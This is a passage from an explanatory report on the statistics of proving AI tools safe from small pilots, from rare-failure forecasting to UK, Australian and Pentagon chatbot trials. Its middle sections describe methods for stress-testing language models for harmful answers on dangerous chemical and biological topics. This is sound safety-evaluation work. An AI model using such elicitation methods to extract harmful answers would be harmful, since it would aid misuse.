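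The argument reached a wider public through driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, started from the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are some 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to support a claim about them. A trial can therefore establish how often minor harm occurs long before it provides useful evidence about deaths.

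Ten years later, one company has driven far enough to make some of these comparisons. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Carol Flannagan, a transportation researcher at the University of Michigan, said the mileage now allows direct comparison with human crash rates. This is strong evidence, but it comes from a working taxi service, so it was available only after the deployment that a pilot is meant to justify.

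Waymo's figures for Atlanta are closer to those of a pilot. Its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, but they would have none about 30% of the time, so the zero proves little by itself. Waymo's claim of statistically significant results in Atlanta rests on airbag deployments and injuries of any severity, which are more common.

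### Forecasting rare behavior from near misses

The main reply to these results is that a record of passes and failures discards information. Language models generate words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer on one attempt and a dangerous one on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular bad behavior. Two pilots of 1,000 requests could both record no failures even if the riskiest request had a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer in the first and a 5% chance in the second. The team, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, used such differences to predict what would happen with many more requests.

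The method has four steps:

1. For each test request, estimate the elicitation probability p by sampling many answers, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that reach it.
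4. Extend the line to the rarer, riskier requests that a larger deployment would include.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel distribution, one of the three, whose tail is nearly straight on this scale.

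Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests typically has a 10^−6 chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is sent, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A trial of 1,000 requests with no harmful answers would not have revealed this increase.

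To test the method on misuse, the team had an AI model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 requests.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. But the average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been far larger. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests rather than just the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250 and too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests tracked one specific harmful sentence. In a more realistic test, the team counted any answer that contained a key piece of dangerous information.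 In some cases, the riskiest request had less than an even chance of success in the small sample but more than an even chance in the large one. The forecasts gave warning in 75% of those cases.

Forecasts of this kind assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, that users don't adapt their requests to the model's refusals, and that the ten riskiest test requests already show the true shape of the tail. A government rollout could easily break the first two assumptions. The study extrapolated at most about a thousandfold, but going from 5,000 tasks to 17 million on the first day is a 3,400-fold extrapolation, and forecasting the first year requires more than a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold further out, but checking it on millions or billions of requests was too expensive.

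An agency could use the method on a chatbot if it could resend old requests many times and recognize bad answers automatically. The method would be much harder to use on a drone, because engineers can repeat a drone's encounters only in simulation. In either case, a steeply rising line is a good reason to delay a rollout, but the forecast is probably less useful for showing that a system is safe, because a reassuring line still depends on all three assumptions.

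Researchers have since looked for ways to measure rare failures with less extrapolation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one based on *importance sampling*. Testers alter a model's internal activity to create a similar but less safe version, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model would be to give it. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas the rule of three requires 30,000 clean samples to rule out a rate above that. But the technique estimates the risk for one request at a time, so testers must already know which requests to worry about. They also need access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial developers often lack.

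*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rare events from the model's answers alone. The method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, testers might find the prompts that produce the longest 10% of answers, search near them for prompts that produce the longest 10% of these already long answers, and repeat. Four such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. The team applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations.

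This works well for answers that run on too long or repeat themselves, the two behaviors the team studied, because both vary by degree. A tool may reveal a secret without first showing milder versions of that failure. The prompts were artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. They contrast their approach with a simulation by OpenAI that uses realistic conversations but loses precision when events become rare enough. Agencies therefore still have no established way to measure very rare failures on realistic requests.

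### Prior evidence and Bayesian estimates

An agency rarely begins a pilot knowing nothing about the tool. Bayesian statistics lets it combine what it knew with what it then observed. Officials first state a *prior*, meaning how probable they consider each possible failure rate, and then update it with the pilot's results. In a simple version of the model that Littlewood and Strigini used, the prior is worth b earlier failure-free tasks. After n more, officials can be 95% sure that the failure rate is below

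3/(b + n).

With b = 0, this is the rule of three again. If another department has run the same version on 100,000 similar tasks without a failure, the bound for the 5,000-task pilot falls from 0.06% to just under 0.003%. Officials who consider those tasks a tenth as relevant as their own would count them as 10,000, which gives a bound of 0.02%.

The formula also shows that a very strong claim depends heavily on the prior. To claim a rate below one in a million after 5,000 tasks, b must be about 2,995,000, so more than 99.8% of the evidence has to come from outside the pilot. Littlewood and Strigini likewise point out that an engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million hours before the next failure must have expected nearly that long before the test began.

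An observer with no useful prior should expect much less. In the same model, after n tasks without a failure, the chance that the next t tasks will all succeed is n/(n + t). After 5,000 clean tasks, the chance that the next 5,000 will also be clean is 50%, but the chance of a first day of 17 million uses without a failure is only about 0.03%.

This calculation assumes that the tool can fail, though some simple programs may be perfect for their purpose. A pilot can hardly show whether a tool is one of them. Suppose officials start out thinking that a tool is equally likely to never fail or to fail once in a million tasks. After 5,000 clean tasks, their confidence that it never fails should rise from 50% to 50.1%.

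Most of the effort therefore goes into justifying the prior. A developer's good record is one possible source, but a short record supports only a modest claim. If all eight of a company's earlier systems met their safety target, and officials knew nothing else, the probability that the ninth will meet it is 9/10. Even this assumes that the ninth resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. In their 2011 review, they were disappointed at how little the profession had recorded about which methods produce reliable software. GAO's 2026 review found agencies that had failed to record lessons from their pilots. Those lessons could also have supplied priors for later pilots.

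Engineers can also design a system so that its safety doesn't depend on proving the software nearly perfect. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants that needed more protection had to add separate safety mechanisms. An agency could likewise have a person review every output. If reviewers caught 90% of errors, the original bound of 10,200 uncaught failures a day would fall to 1,020.

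That figure holds only if reviewers catch the tool's errors as reliably as other errors. When separate teams write programs for the same job, the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and people and AI tools may share difficulties too. An ambiguous medical record could mislead both the tool and a tired reviewer. A pilot that includes human review should record how often the tool makes an error that the reviewer misses, instead of measuring the tool's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate separately and multiplying them.

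## Public programs that were tried small and then run at full scale

Even a perfect count of a pilot's failures describes only the offices, staff and tasks that took part. Economists have examined how far such results carry over by comparing small or early trials of public programs with larger or later ones. None of these programs involved AI, and the researchers nearly always measured benefits, such as test scores or saved electricity, rather than accidents. A smaller benefit at scale does not imply more harm, because people may simply be ignoring the program, and a tool that people ignore does little damage. The reasons results change are more useful here than the size of the change, because most of them would also affect an error rate.

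*The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) sorts the reasons effects shrink at scale into three groups. The early result may be partly luck, the participants may differ from the wider population, or the situation may change, including the staff, the effort and the program itself. In the paper's model, effects shrink even when every researcher is honest. People who expect to gain most from a program need the least persuasion to join a trial, so a researcher on a fixed budget will tend to recruit them. AI trials that rely on volunteers have the same problem.

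### Favorable sites

The company Opower mailed households reports that compared their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggested ways to save. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, gathered results from 111 randomized trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households at 58 US utilities. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites, which had 508,000 households, to predict the average saving at the other 101. Depending on the method, the prediction was about 1.67% or 1.92% of electricity use, but the actual saving was 1.26%. In a national program, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

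The first ten trials were large, randomized and spread around the country, but they did not accurately predict the results at later sites, even after adjustment for known differences between households. Later sites had more homes with electric heating, which respond more strongly to the reports, so one adjustment raised the forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point, moving it further from the actual result. Forecasts for individual sites were not correlated with their actual results.

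Allcott calls this problem *site selection bias*, which occurs when the chance that a place tries or evaluates a program is correlated with how well the program works there. Utilities began with heavy users of electricity, who had the most to cut, and each later group of customers saved on average 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more. Profit-making utilities tended to wait for proof, and their customers saved less. Little of the early selection among utilities was deliberate, since nobody yet knew where the reports would work best. The utility characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites.

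An agency makes a similar choice when it starts its AI pilot in the office with the cleanest data and the most enthusiastic manager. This may be a sensible way to begin, but the other offices could have a higher failure rate on the same kinds of cases.

In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation for hardened arteries in the neck, admitting only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. After the trials gave good results, use of the operation nearly doubled. Allcott describes a 1998 study by Wennberg and colleagues that then found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been the better choice for some patients and hospitals.

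Officials can also make a site more favorable after choosing it. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) examines 633 policy experiments that Chinese ministries had started since 1980. More than 80% took place in areas with better economic conditions than those left out. During an experiment, local governments spent almost 5% more on the relevant parts of their budgets, especially where politicians had good prospects of promotion, and this extra spending disappeared when the policy went national. The central government did not fully correct for such advantages. A policy was more likely to become national if its test area happened to receive a windfall from land revenue, which had nothing to do with the policy's merits. An agency can avoid part of this problem by limiting a pilot's budget and technical support to what it could provide everywhere, and by recording any extra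 help from the vendor.

The bias has a simple form. Let R be the failure rate at a site, and let D equal 1 if the site is in the pilot and 0 if it is not. If all sites handle the same number of cases, then

mean R in pilot sites − mean R in all sites = Cov(D, R) / Pr(D = 1),

where Pr(D = 1) is the share of sites in the pilot and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when the pilot favors sites with few failures. Suppose a tool fails in 0.5% of cases at an agency's 20 best-run offices and in 2% at the other 80. The true overall rate is 1.7%. A pilot in ten of the best offices would point to 0.5%, and extending it to all 20 would only make officials more confident in the wrong figure. Ten offices drawn at random would give 1.7% on average.

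Choosing sites at random makes the covariance zero on average, even if no one knows which features of a site matter. In Allcott's simulations, even a fairly small random sample of the 111 Opower sites predicted the overall average better than the sites that had actually gone first. Statistical adjustment for differences between utilities was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, which is more than most agencies would include in a pilot. An agency that can afford only a few sites can divide its offices into groups, such as urban and rural, and draw at random from each. If offices can refuse to take part, the agency should put extra effort into recruiting the reluctant ones.

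Site selection does not always inflate a pilot's results. Wang and Yang cite research that found little site selection bias in experiments with cash transfers and small loans. Because this bias varies, an agency cannot correct a pilot's error rate by a standard percentage and has to find out how its own pilot sites differ from the places where the system would later run.

### A change in who runs the program

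Choosing pilot sites at random solves only part of the problem if a specialist team runs the pilot and then hands the system to an ordinary department. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) directly tested the effect of changing who runs a program. They randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three equal groups. One group was to receive an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract managed by the charity World Vision, and another was to receive a teacher on an identical contract managed by the Kenyan government. The third received no extra teacher.

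Test scores in the charity's schools rose by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the third group, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. In the government's schools they rose by 0.02, which is effectively zero. These figures adjust for the schools' earlier scores. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, which are nearly the same. Bold and colleagues have good reason to prefer the adjusted figures, because the randomly assigned groups happened to start with different scores. Still, the result is less certain than the adjusted figures alone suggest.

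Observable differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Schools under the government received fewer monitoring visits and their teachers waited longer for their salaries, but only the salary delays were associated with smaller gains in test scores. The national teachers' union also fought the government's plans and demanded permanent jobs for the new staff. Bold and colleagues argue that this weakened the incentive created by temporary contracts, since teachers who expect a permanent job have less reason to worry about renewal. The charity's teachers showed no such effect.

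The experiment ran from June 2010 to October 2011, but under political pressure the education ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide in October 2010, without waiting for the results. It also passed over the versions that had worked best in its own schools. One of these versions combined higher pay and central hiring with training for the parents' committees that oversaw the teachers. It raised scores by about half a standard deviation, but the estimate is rough because it comes from only four schools.

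Research teams also tend to have unusually motivated staff. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind point out in *What Can We Learn From Experiments?* that graduate students may work on small trials in return for a good reference, and a national program cannot recruit that way. An AI pilot has a similar advantage if the vendor's engineers answer every question within minutes. A pilot designer can use ordinary staff, training and technical support from the start, or copy the Kenyan design and randomly assign some offices to the specialist team and the rest to the regular department. Any increase in uncorrected errors under the regular department would then show how much of the pilot's safety came from the specialists.

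Government teachers can match a charity's results. *Building Resilient Education Systems* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2023) reports trials of weekly 20-minute mathematics lessons by telephone during COVID-19 school closures in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda. In Nepal and the Philippines, the lessons were randomly assigned to charity instructors or government teachers. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations with the charities and 0.31 with the government, a difference that chance could easily explain. The average gain across all five countries was 0.30 to 0.35, compared with 0.12 in the original trial in Botswana, according to Ideas for India's *Building resilient education systems*. The effect grew as the program spread, but conditions differed between countries, and the gains were largest where schools had closed for longest.

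Angrist and colleagues suggest that the lessons worked across countries because most families had a mobile phone and because instructors matched each lesson to the child's level, a method that had already worked elsewhere. A cheaper version that used only text messages produced an average gain of 0.08 and had no effect in Kenya or Nepal. A government that kept the messages and dropped the calls would have expanded a much weaker program under the same name. An agency would make the same mistake if it had a person check every answer in its AI pilot but stopped the checks after the rollout.

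### Trials that drop out of the record

Officials who plan a program often rely on published trials, and failed trials are less likely to be published. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied *nudges*, which are small changes, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that encourage people to do something without changing their financial incentives. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in 26 academic papers, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two units that work with US federal and local governments. The 1.4-point average covers every eligible trial the units ran, including those with disappointing results.

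The academic trials were also much smaller, with a median of 484 people receiving each nudge, against 10,006 in the government trials. The typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, which implies that an estimate had to be at least about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 1.4 points, only about one such trial in eleven would reach that threshold, and each of those would overstate the effect at least threefold. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academics were ten times less likely to write up and publish trials without a significant result. Correcting for this reduces the academic average from 8.7 to 3.9 points, which accounts for about 60% to 70% of the gap with the government trials.

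Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academics used personal contact more often, while the government units relied on letters and emails. The comparison does not follow the same nudges from small trials to large ones, so it cannot show how much any particular nudge weakened as it spread. It is better evidence about the record that planners rely on.

Government AI pilots can be distorted in the same way when agencies leave disappointing tools undocumented, as Veterans Affairs did with SoKat. Agencies could register each pilot before it starts, state which failures they will count, and report the results whatever they are. The two nudge units kept such records for all their trials, and the federal unit publishes its results.

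Competition adds to the problem even if nobody hides anything. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues compare this effect to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. Suppose an agency tests ten vendors' tools on 500 tasks each, and every tool has a true failure rate of 2%. Each should fail about ten times, but the luckiest will typically fail only five or six times. The agency would then choose a tool that looks almost twice as safe as it is. Testing the winner again on new tasks would give a fairer estimate.

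For claims that a program works, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recommend waiting until the *post-study probability*, the chance that a statistically significant finding is true, reaches at least 95%. If π is the share of tested ideas that really work, and chance produces a false positive 5% of the time, this probability is

power · π / (power · π + 0.05 · (1 − π)),

where power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect. With power of 80% and one good idea in ten, a single positive trial gives a probability of 64%. A second, independent success raises it to about 97%. But repetition protects only against luck. Opower's program had ten large trials behind it before the average saving fell, because the early sites shared advantages that later ones lacked.

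### Effects of scale itself

Some changes appear only when a program becomes large. After a Tennessee experiment with smaller school classes gave promising results, California reduced class sizes statewide and needed many more teachers. According to research cited by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, more of its teachers then lacked experience and full certification, which reduced the benefit, particularly in schools with many poor and minority pupils. A trial in a few schools would not have exhausted the supply of good teachers. Tennessee had a different problem. It gave its poorest districts money for smaller classes, but the average class shrank only from 26 pupils to 25, and scores did not improve.

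Running a program at a larger scale can also have advantages. When states expanded a program to improve behavior in schools, the cost per school fell as the states developed their own trainers. A large AI deployment might likewise have the budget for a permanent testing team, which would be too expensive for any pilot.

*The Economics of Scaleup*, by Davis, Guryan and colleagues, describes the planner's difficulty as a Catch-22, because it seems that only a test at scale can show whether a program works at scale. A small trial cannot reproduce failures that arise when many AI systems interact, but it can imitate the staffing of a full rollout. Suppose an agency needs 20 people to check an AI tool's output during a pilot and 2,000 after the rollout. If it hires the 20 best applicants for the pilot, it learns how well the tool performs with reviewers who will be in short supply later. It could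 instead identify the 2,000 people it would eventually hire and draw 20 of them at random. The pilot would probably record more missed errors, but its rate of missed errors would be closer to the rate after the rollout.

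## Trials of AI assistants among government staff

Governments have run their largest measured AI pilots on office assistants, which are chatbots that draft text, summarize documents and take meeting notes. Britain and Australia gave thousands of civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and published what the staff thought of it. The US Defense Department opened a platform called GenAI.mil to about three million people at once, and its officials mostly describe the results by counting users. Satisfied users and high user counts show that people want a tool, but officials can easily mistake them for evidence that it is safe.

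### Three trials of Copilot

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that 20,000 employees of 12 UK government organizations held Copilot licenses from September 30 to December 31, 2024. Earlier trials in these organizations had involved at most 300 licenses. One of the 12, the Department for Business and Trade, also studied its own 1,000 licenses more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

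Australia's trial ran from January to June 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* lists over 7,769 licenses in almost 60 agencies, which is roughly consistent with the more than 7,600 staff reported in Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Executive summary* gives a lower figure, over 5,765, which may have been counted differently.

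| | UK cross-government trial | UK trade department | Australian trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Licenses shared among departments in line with staff numbers | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | Volunteers and staff nominated by their agencies |
| Comparison with non-users | None reported | Six non-users gave their views and five others did test tasks | None reported; surveys before, during and after |
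| Main data | 7,115 survey replies and usage data on 14,500 people | 300 diaries, 13 interviews with users, 11 people observed at work | 831 replies to the final survey, 17 focus groups |
| Main result | 26 minutes saved a day, by users' own estimates | Small time savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity | 69% thought they worked faster, 61% thought their work improved |
| Errors | Users' comments, no count | 22% had noticed false or misleading information | Most focus-group members had met errors, no rate |
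| Data leaks | Concerns, no count | No forbidden uses mentioned in interviews | Inappropriate access to sensitive information, no count |

None of these trials randomly gave Copilot to some staff, withheld it from similar colleagues and measured the work of both groups. The trade department came closest by giving some licenses to randomly chosen staff who had not asked for them, but those staff were less likely to take part in the evaluation. Volunteers filled in 82% of the diaries. There were about 700 volunteers and 300 randomly chosen staff, so roughly 35% of the volunteers responded, compared with 18% of the others. Statistical tests showed no difference in satisfaction between the two groups, so the department did not reweight its results. However, the tests covered only people who returned a diary, and people who found the assistant useless had little reason to spend a week recording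 its use.

The cross-government survey probably has the same bias. About 36% of license holders replied, and only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot. The usage data suggest that about 20% of license holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that keen users were more likely to reply.

In Australia, survey replies fell from 1,556 before the trial to 831 at the end, and only 330 people completed both surveys. According to IDM's *APS Copilot Trial Highlights Information Governance Shortcomings*, many staff gave up on the tool after a poor first experience or because checking its output took longer than doing the work themselves. An estimate of the error rate depends on replies from people who stopped because the answers were wrong.

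Evaluators at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tried to correct for this kind of bias. They had not assigned licenses at random and had no measurements from before the trial, so they adjusted their results for users' demographics, jobs and enthusiasm for AI. They acknowledged that some bias probably remained. Allcott's electricity forecasts were wrong despite similar adjustments.

### Felt and measured time savings

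The British figure of 26 minutes a day comes from a survey question near the end of the trial. Staff chose a bracket for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators took the middle of each bracket, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. Capping the top bracket may understate the savings of the heaviest users, but non-response creates more uncertainty. If the people who did not reply had saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 license holders would be about nine minutes a day. The minister responsible told UK Parliament (2025) that the experiment had used a "robust methodology", which overstates the strength of a survey without a comparison group.

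The trade department asked better questions. For each task, staff recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without the tool. The evaluators counted the time as lost if staff discarded the output or did the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from two hours per task to 0.6 hours, and turned an apparent saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

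The department also watched 11 people at work, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored their output from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used the tool.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a presentation slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarizing reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
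| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Each comparison involved three people with Copilot and two or three without, so one unusually skilled person could have changed any of these results. The department advised readers to treat them with caution, but they are the only figures from the three trials that compare accuracy with and without the assistant. Copilot users made the slide much faster but much less accurately, so measuring only time would have made the assistant look successful on that task.

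METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared perceived and measured time savings more rigorously in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 experienced programmers and decided at random whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use AI.

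METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools, and the raw results suggested a speedup. In February 2026 it warned that this estimate was unreliable, because some programmers declined to take part, or held back tasks, rather than work without AI. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The finding about self-reports is more likely to hold, because it concerns people's judgment of their own work. The programmers misjudged whether AI had saved them time even though they could watch the clock. Office staff get much less feedback about errors, since someone who sends a briefing with a false sentence may never hear about it.

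Managers in Australian government trials gave mixed assessments of Copilot. In the final survey of the larger trial, about 65% of managers thought it had made their teams more efficient and improved their work. In a smaller trial at the Australian Treasury, iStart's *Treasury Copilot trial* reports that 59% of managers saw no effect on work processes, compared with 34% of participants. IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* reports that the Treasury's evaluators calculated a mid-level employee would need to save only 13 minutes a week to cover the cost of the license. Because this threshold is so low, an agency can justify expansion on cost grounds before anyone has measured the errors.

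### Errors that staff noticed

The cross-government survey covered familiarity with AI, usage, effectiveness, time saved and feelings about losing the tool. It did not cover errors, so they appear only in comments and focus groups. A participant from human resources worried about mistakes in grievance cases, and one from finance said that Copilot struggled with complex data and often drew on outside sources without verifying them. These comments identify failures worth testing for, but they do not show how often those failures happen.

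The trade department did ask whether users had encountered false or misleading information that Copilot presented as fact. Of the 300 respondents, 22% had, 43% had not, and 11% were unsure. Most of the rest did not answer. These are shares of people, so they do not directly give the failure rate R, which is a share of tasks. Most respondents completed their diaries about halfway through the pilot, when the average user would have taken about 36 actions with Copilot. If errors fell evenly across users, 22% would correspond to about one noticed falsehood in 145 actions. Respondents were probably heavier users than average, which would lower the estimate, and they must have missed some errors, which would raise it. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

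How many errors users notice depends on how carefully they check. Some of the department's interviewees did not review every output, particularly when they did not plan to share it. In 15% of the recorded data-analysis tasks, users either did not check the result or could not compare the effort of checking it with that of their usual checks. Data analysis was also one of the two tasks on which the observed Copilot users scored worst.

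The Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity* reports that many Australian participants checked Copilot's text closely because they feared it contained invented facts, and sometimes read entire documents to do so. This checking reduced the time they saved, so the most careful users may have looked the least productive. An agency that rewards speed after a rollout could end up with less checking than it had in its trial.

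Supervisors may not catch errors that users miss. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, 61% of managers surveyed during the Australian trial could not confidently identify Copilot's output. Managers who do not know which paragraphs an assistant wrote cannot give them extra scrutiny. Managers may also be less suspicious of a fluent draft than a clumsy one.

The British evaluators could have measured the error rate directly with little staff time. If experts had spent ten minutes checking each of 3,000 outputs drawn at random from across the trial, the work would have taken 500 hours. By comparison, at 26 minutes a day each, the 20,000 license holders would together have been saving almost 8,700 hours every working day. If the experts had found no serious errors, the rule of three would have put the rate of such errors below about 0.1%. If they had found some,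 the departments would have learned which tasks to keep away from the assistant.

### Access to sensitive files

Copilot can retrieve any document that its user has permission to open. This is a safeguard when permissions are well kept, but in many offices old folders are open to far more people than anyone intended. Staff do not notice because they would never browse those folders, but an assistant that searches everything at once can disclose their contents. The Government Digital Service warned departments about this risk. The Australian evaluators concluded that Copilot could magnify the effects of poor data security, and IDM reports that they found cases of sensitive information being inappropriately accessed and shared.

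A small trial may not expose a file that a department has left open by mistake. Suppose the file contains staff medical records, and each Copilot user has a one in 1,000 chance per month of asking something that brings it up. With 300 users, there is a 26% chance that at least one person will see the file in a given month. With 20,000 users and the same software and permissions, about 20 people will see it each month.

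A security review done before a trial can also go out of date. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency told a Senate committee that it wanted to look further into how well "point in time" assessments work, according to IDM's *DTA Reveals Early Insights from Government Copilot Trial*. Partway through the British trial, for example, Microsoft added agents, customized assistants that connect Copilot to an organization's own data. The evaluators left agents out of the study because they were added too late, although departments were eager to use them more widely. Participants who tried the agents found that they struggled to identify which documents an answer came from.

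The trials contain even less evidence about misuse. Interviewees at the trade department mentioned no use that broke its rules, but there were only 13 of them, and they were talking to their own employer's evaluators. Some had not read the security guidance. Others confused the licensed Copilot with a separate Microsoft chatbot that the department considered less secure.

### NIPRGPT and Task Force Lima

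The Pentagon's first large chatbot trial began in June 2024, when the Air Force released NIPRGPT on NIPRNet, the military's main unclassified network. The Air Force presented it as an experiment. Staff could try generative AI on real work without sending data to a commercial website, and the service would learn about computing efficiency, security compliance and useful applications. About 700,000 people across the department used it, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from the advocacy group Special Operations Association of America. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public evaluation of NIPRGPT's accuracy, misuse or data leaks.

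The Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks in April 2025 because of concerns about cybersecurity and data governance, while the Air Force kept it running until the end of the year. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell which service made the right decision.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to study generative AI across the department. The task force belonged to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which reported the findings in December 2024. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* described pilots as a critical first step but said they already faced "substantial challenges", especially when units tried to expand them. Computing power was scarce even for the most advanced pilots. The task force also listed invented answers, unexplained reasoning, security weaknesses and a limited set of test methods among the technology's problems.

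Many of the pilots depended on "visionary leaders with deep technical knowledge" who could work with commercial developers. This is another case of site selection bias, because a unit whose commander understands language models will probably choose suitable tasks and notice bad answers.

The task force recommended more pilots, with test and evaluation teams inside them. Unlike a survey three months later, testers who are present while people work can measure what share of the errors users catch and note which version of the model produced each failure. The task force also wanted experimental environments where the department could learn the technology's limits before giving it to everyone.

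At the same time, it recommended faster expansion of NIPRGPT and a similar Army tool, CamoGPT, because staff might otherwise paste sensitive information into commercial chatbots. This conflicts with the advice to learn the limits first. Quick access reduces leaks to outside companies, while testing takes time and mostly concerns the quality of the answers. The department soon had to choose between quick access and testing first on a much larger scale.

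### From 80,000 users to 1.7 million

On December 9, 2025, the War Department (2025), as the administration calls the Defense Department, announced GenAI.mil with a version of Google's Gemini as its first model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to start using it immediately and to use AI in their work every day. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on members' screens, and that at least one senior Army official wondered whether hackers had sent it.

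The platform spread quickly. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that a Pentagon official counted 1.1 million unique users by early February 2026. Kelley's (2026) *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* reports almost 1.7 million by early July. These totals are cumulative, so the July count still includes people who logged in only once, in December.

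Some reports presented total users as daily users. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quotes Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, as saying that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) then described them as daily users. The department's own figures contradict this. By May, 1.3 million people had sent just over 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts each since the launch, or two a week. If just the 1.1 million people counted in February had each sent one prompt every weekday, they would have sent more than 70 million by May 1.

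Later statements were more precise. CDAO (2026) said in June that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). His estimate of daily use amounts to 29% of the total, which is plausible given that one participant in three used Copilot daily in Australia's trial and about 30% of license holders at the British trade department were active on an average working day.

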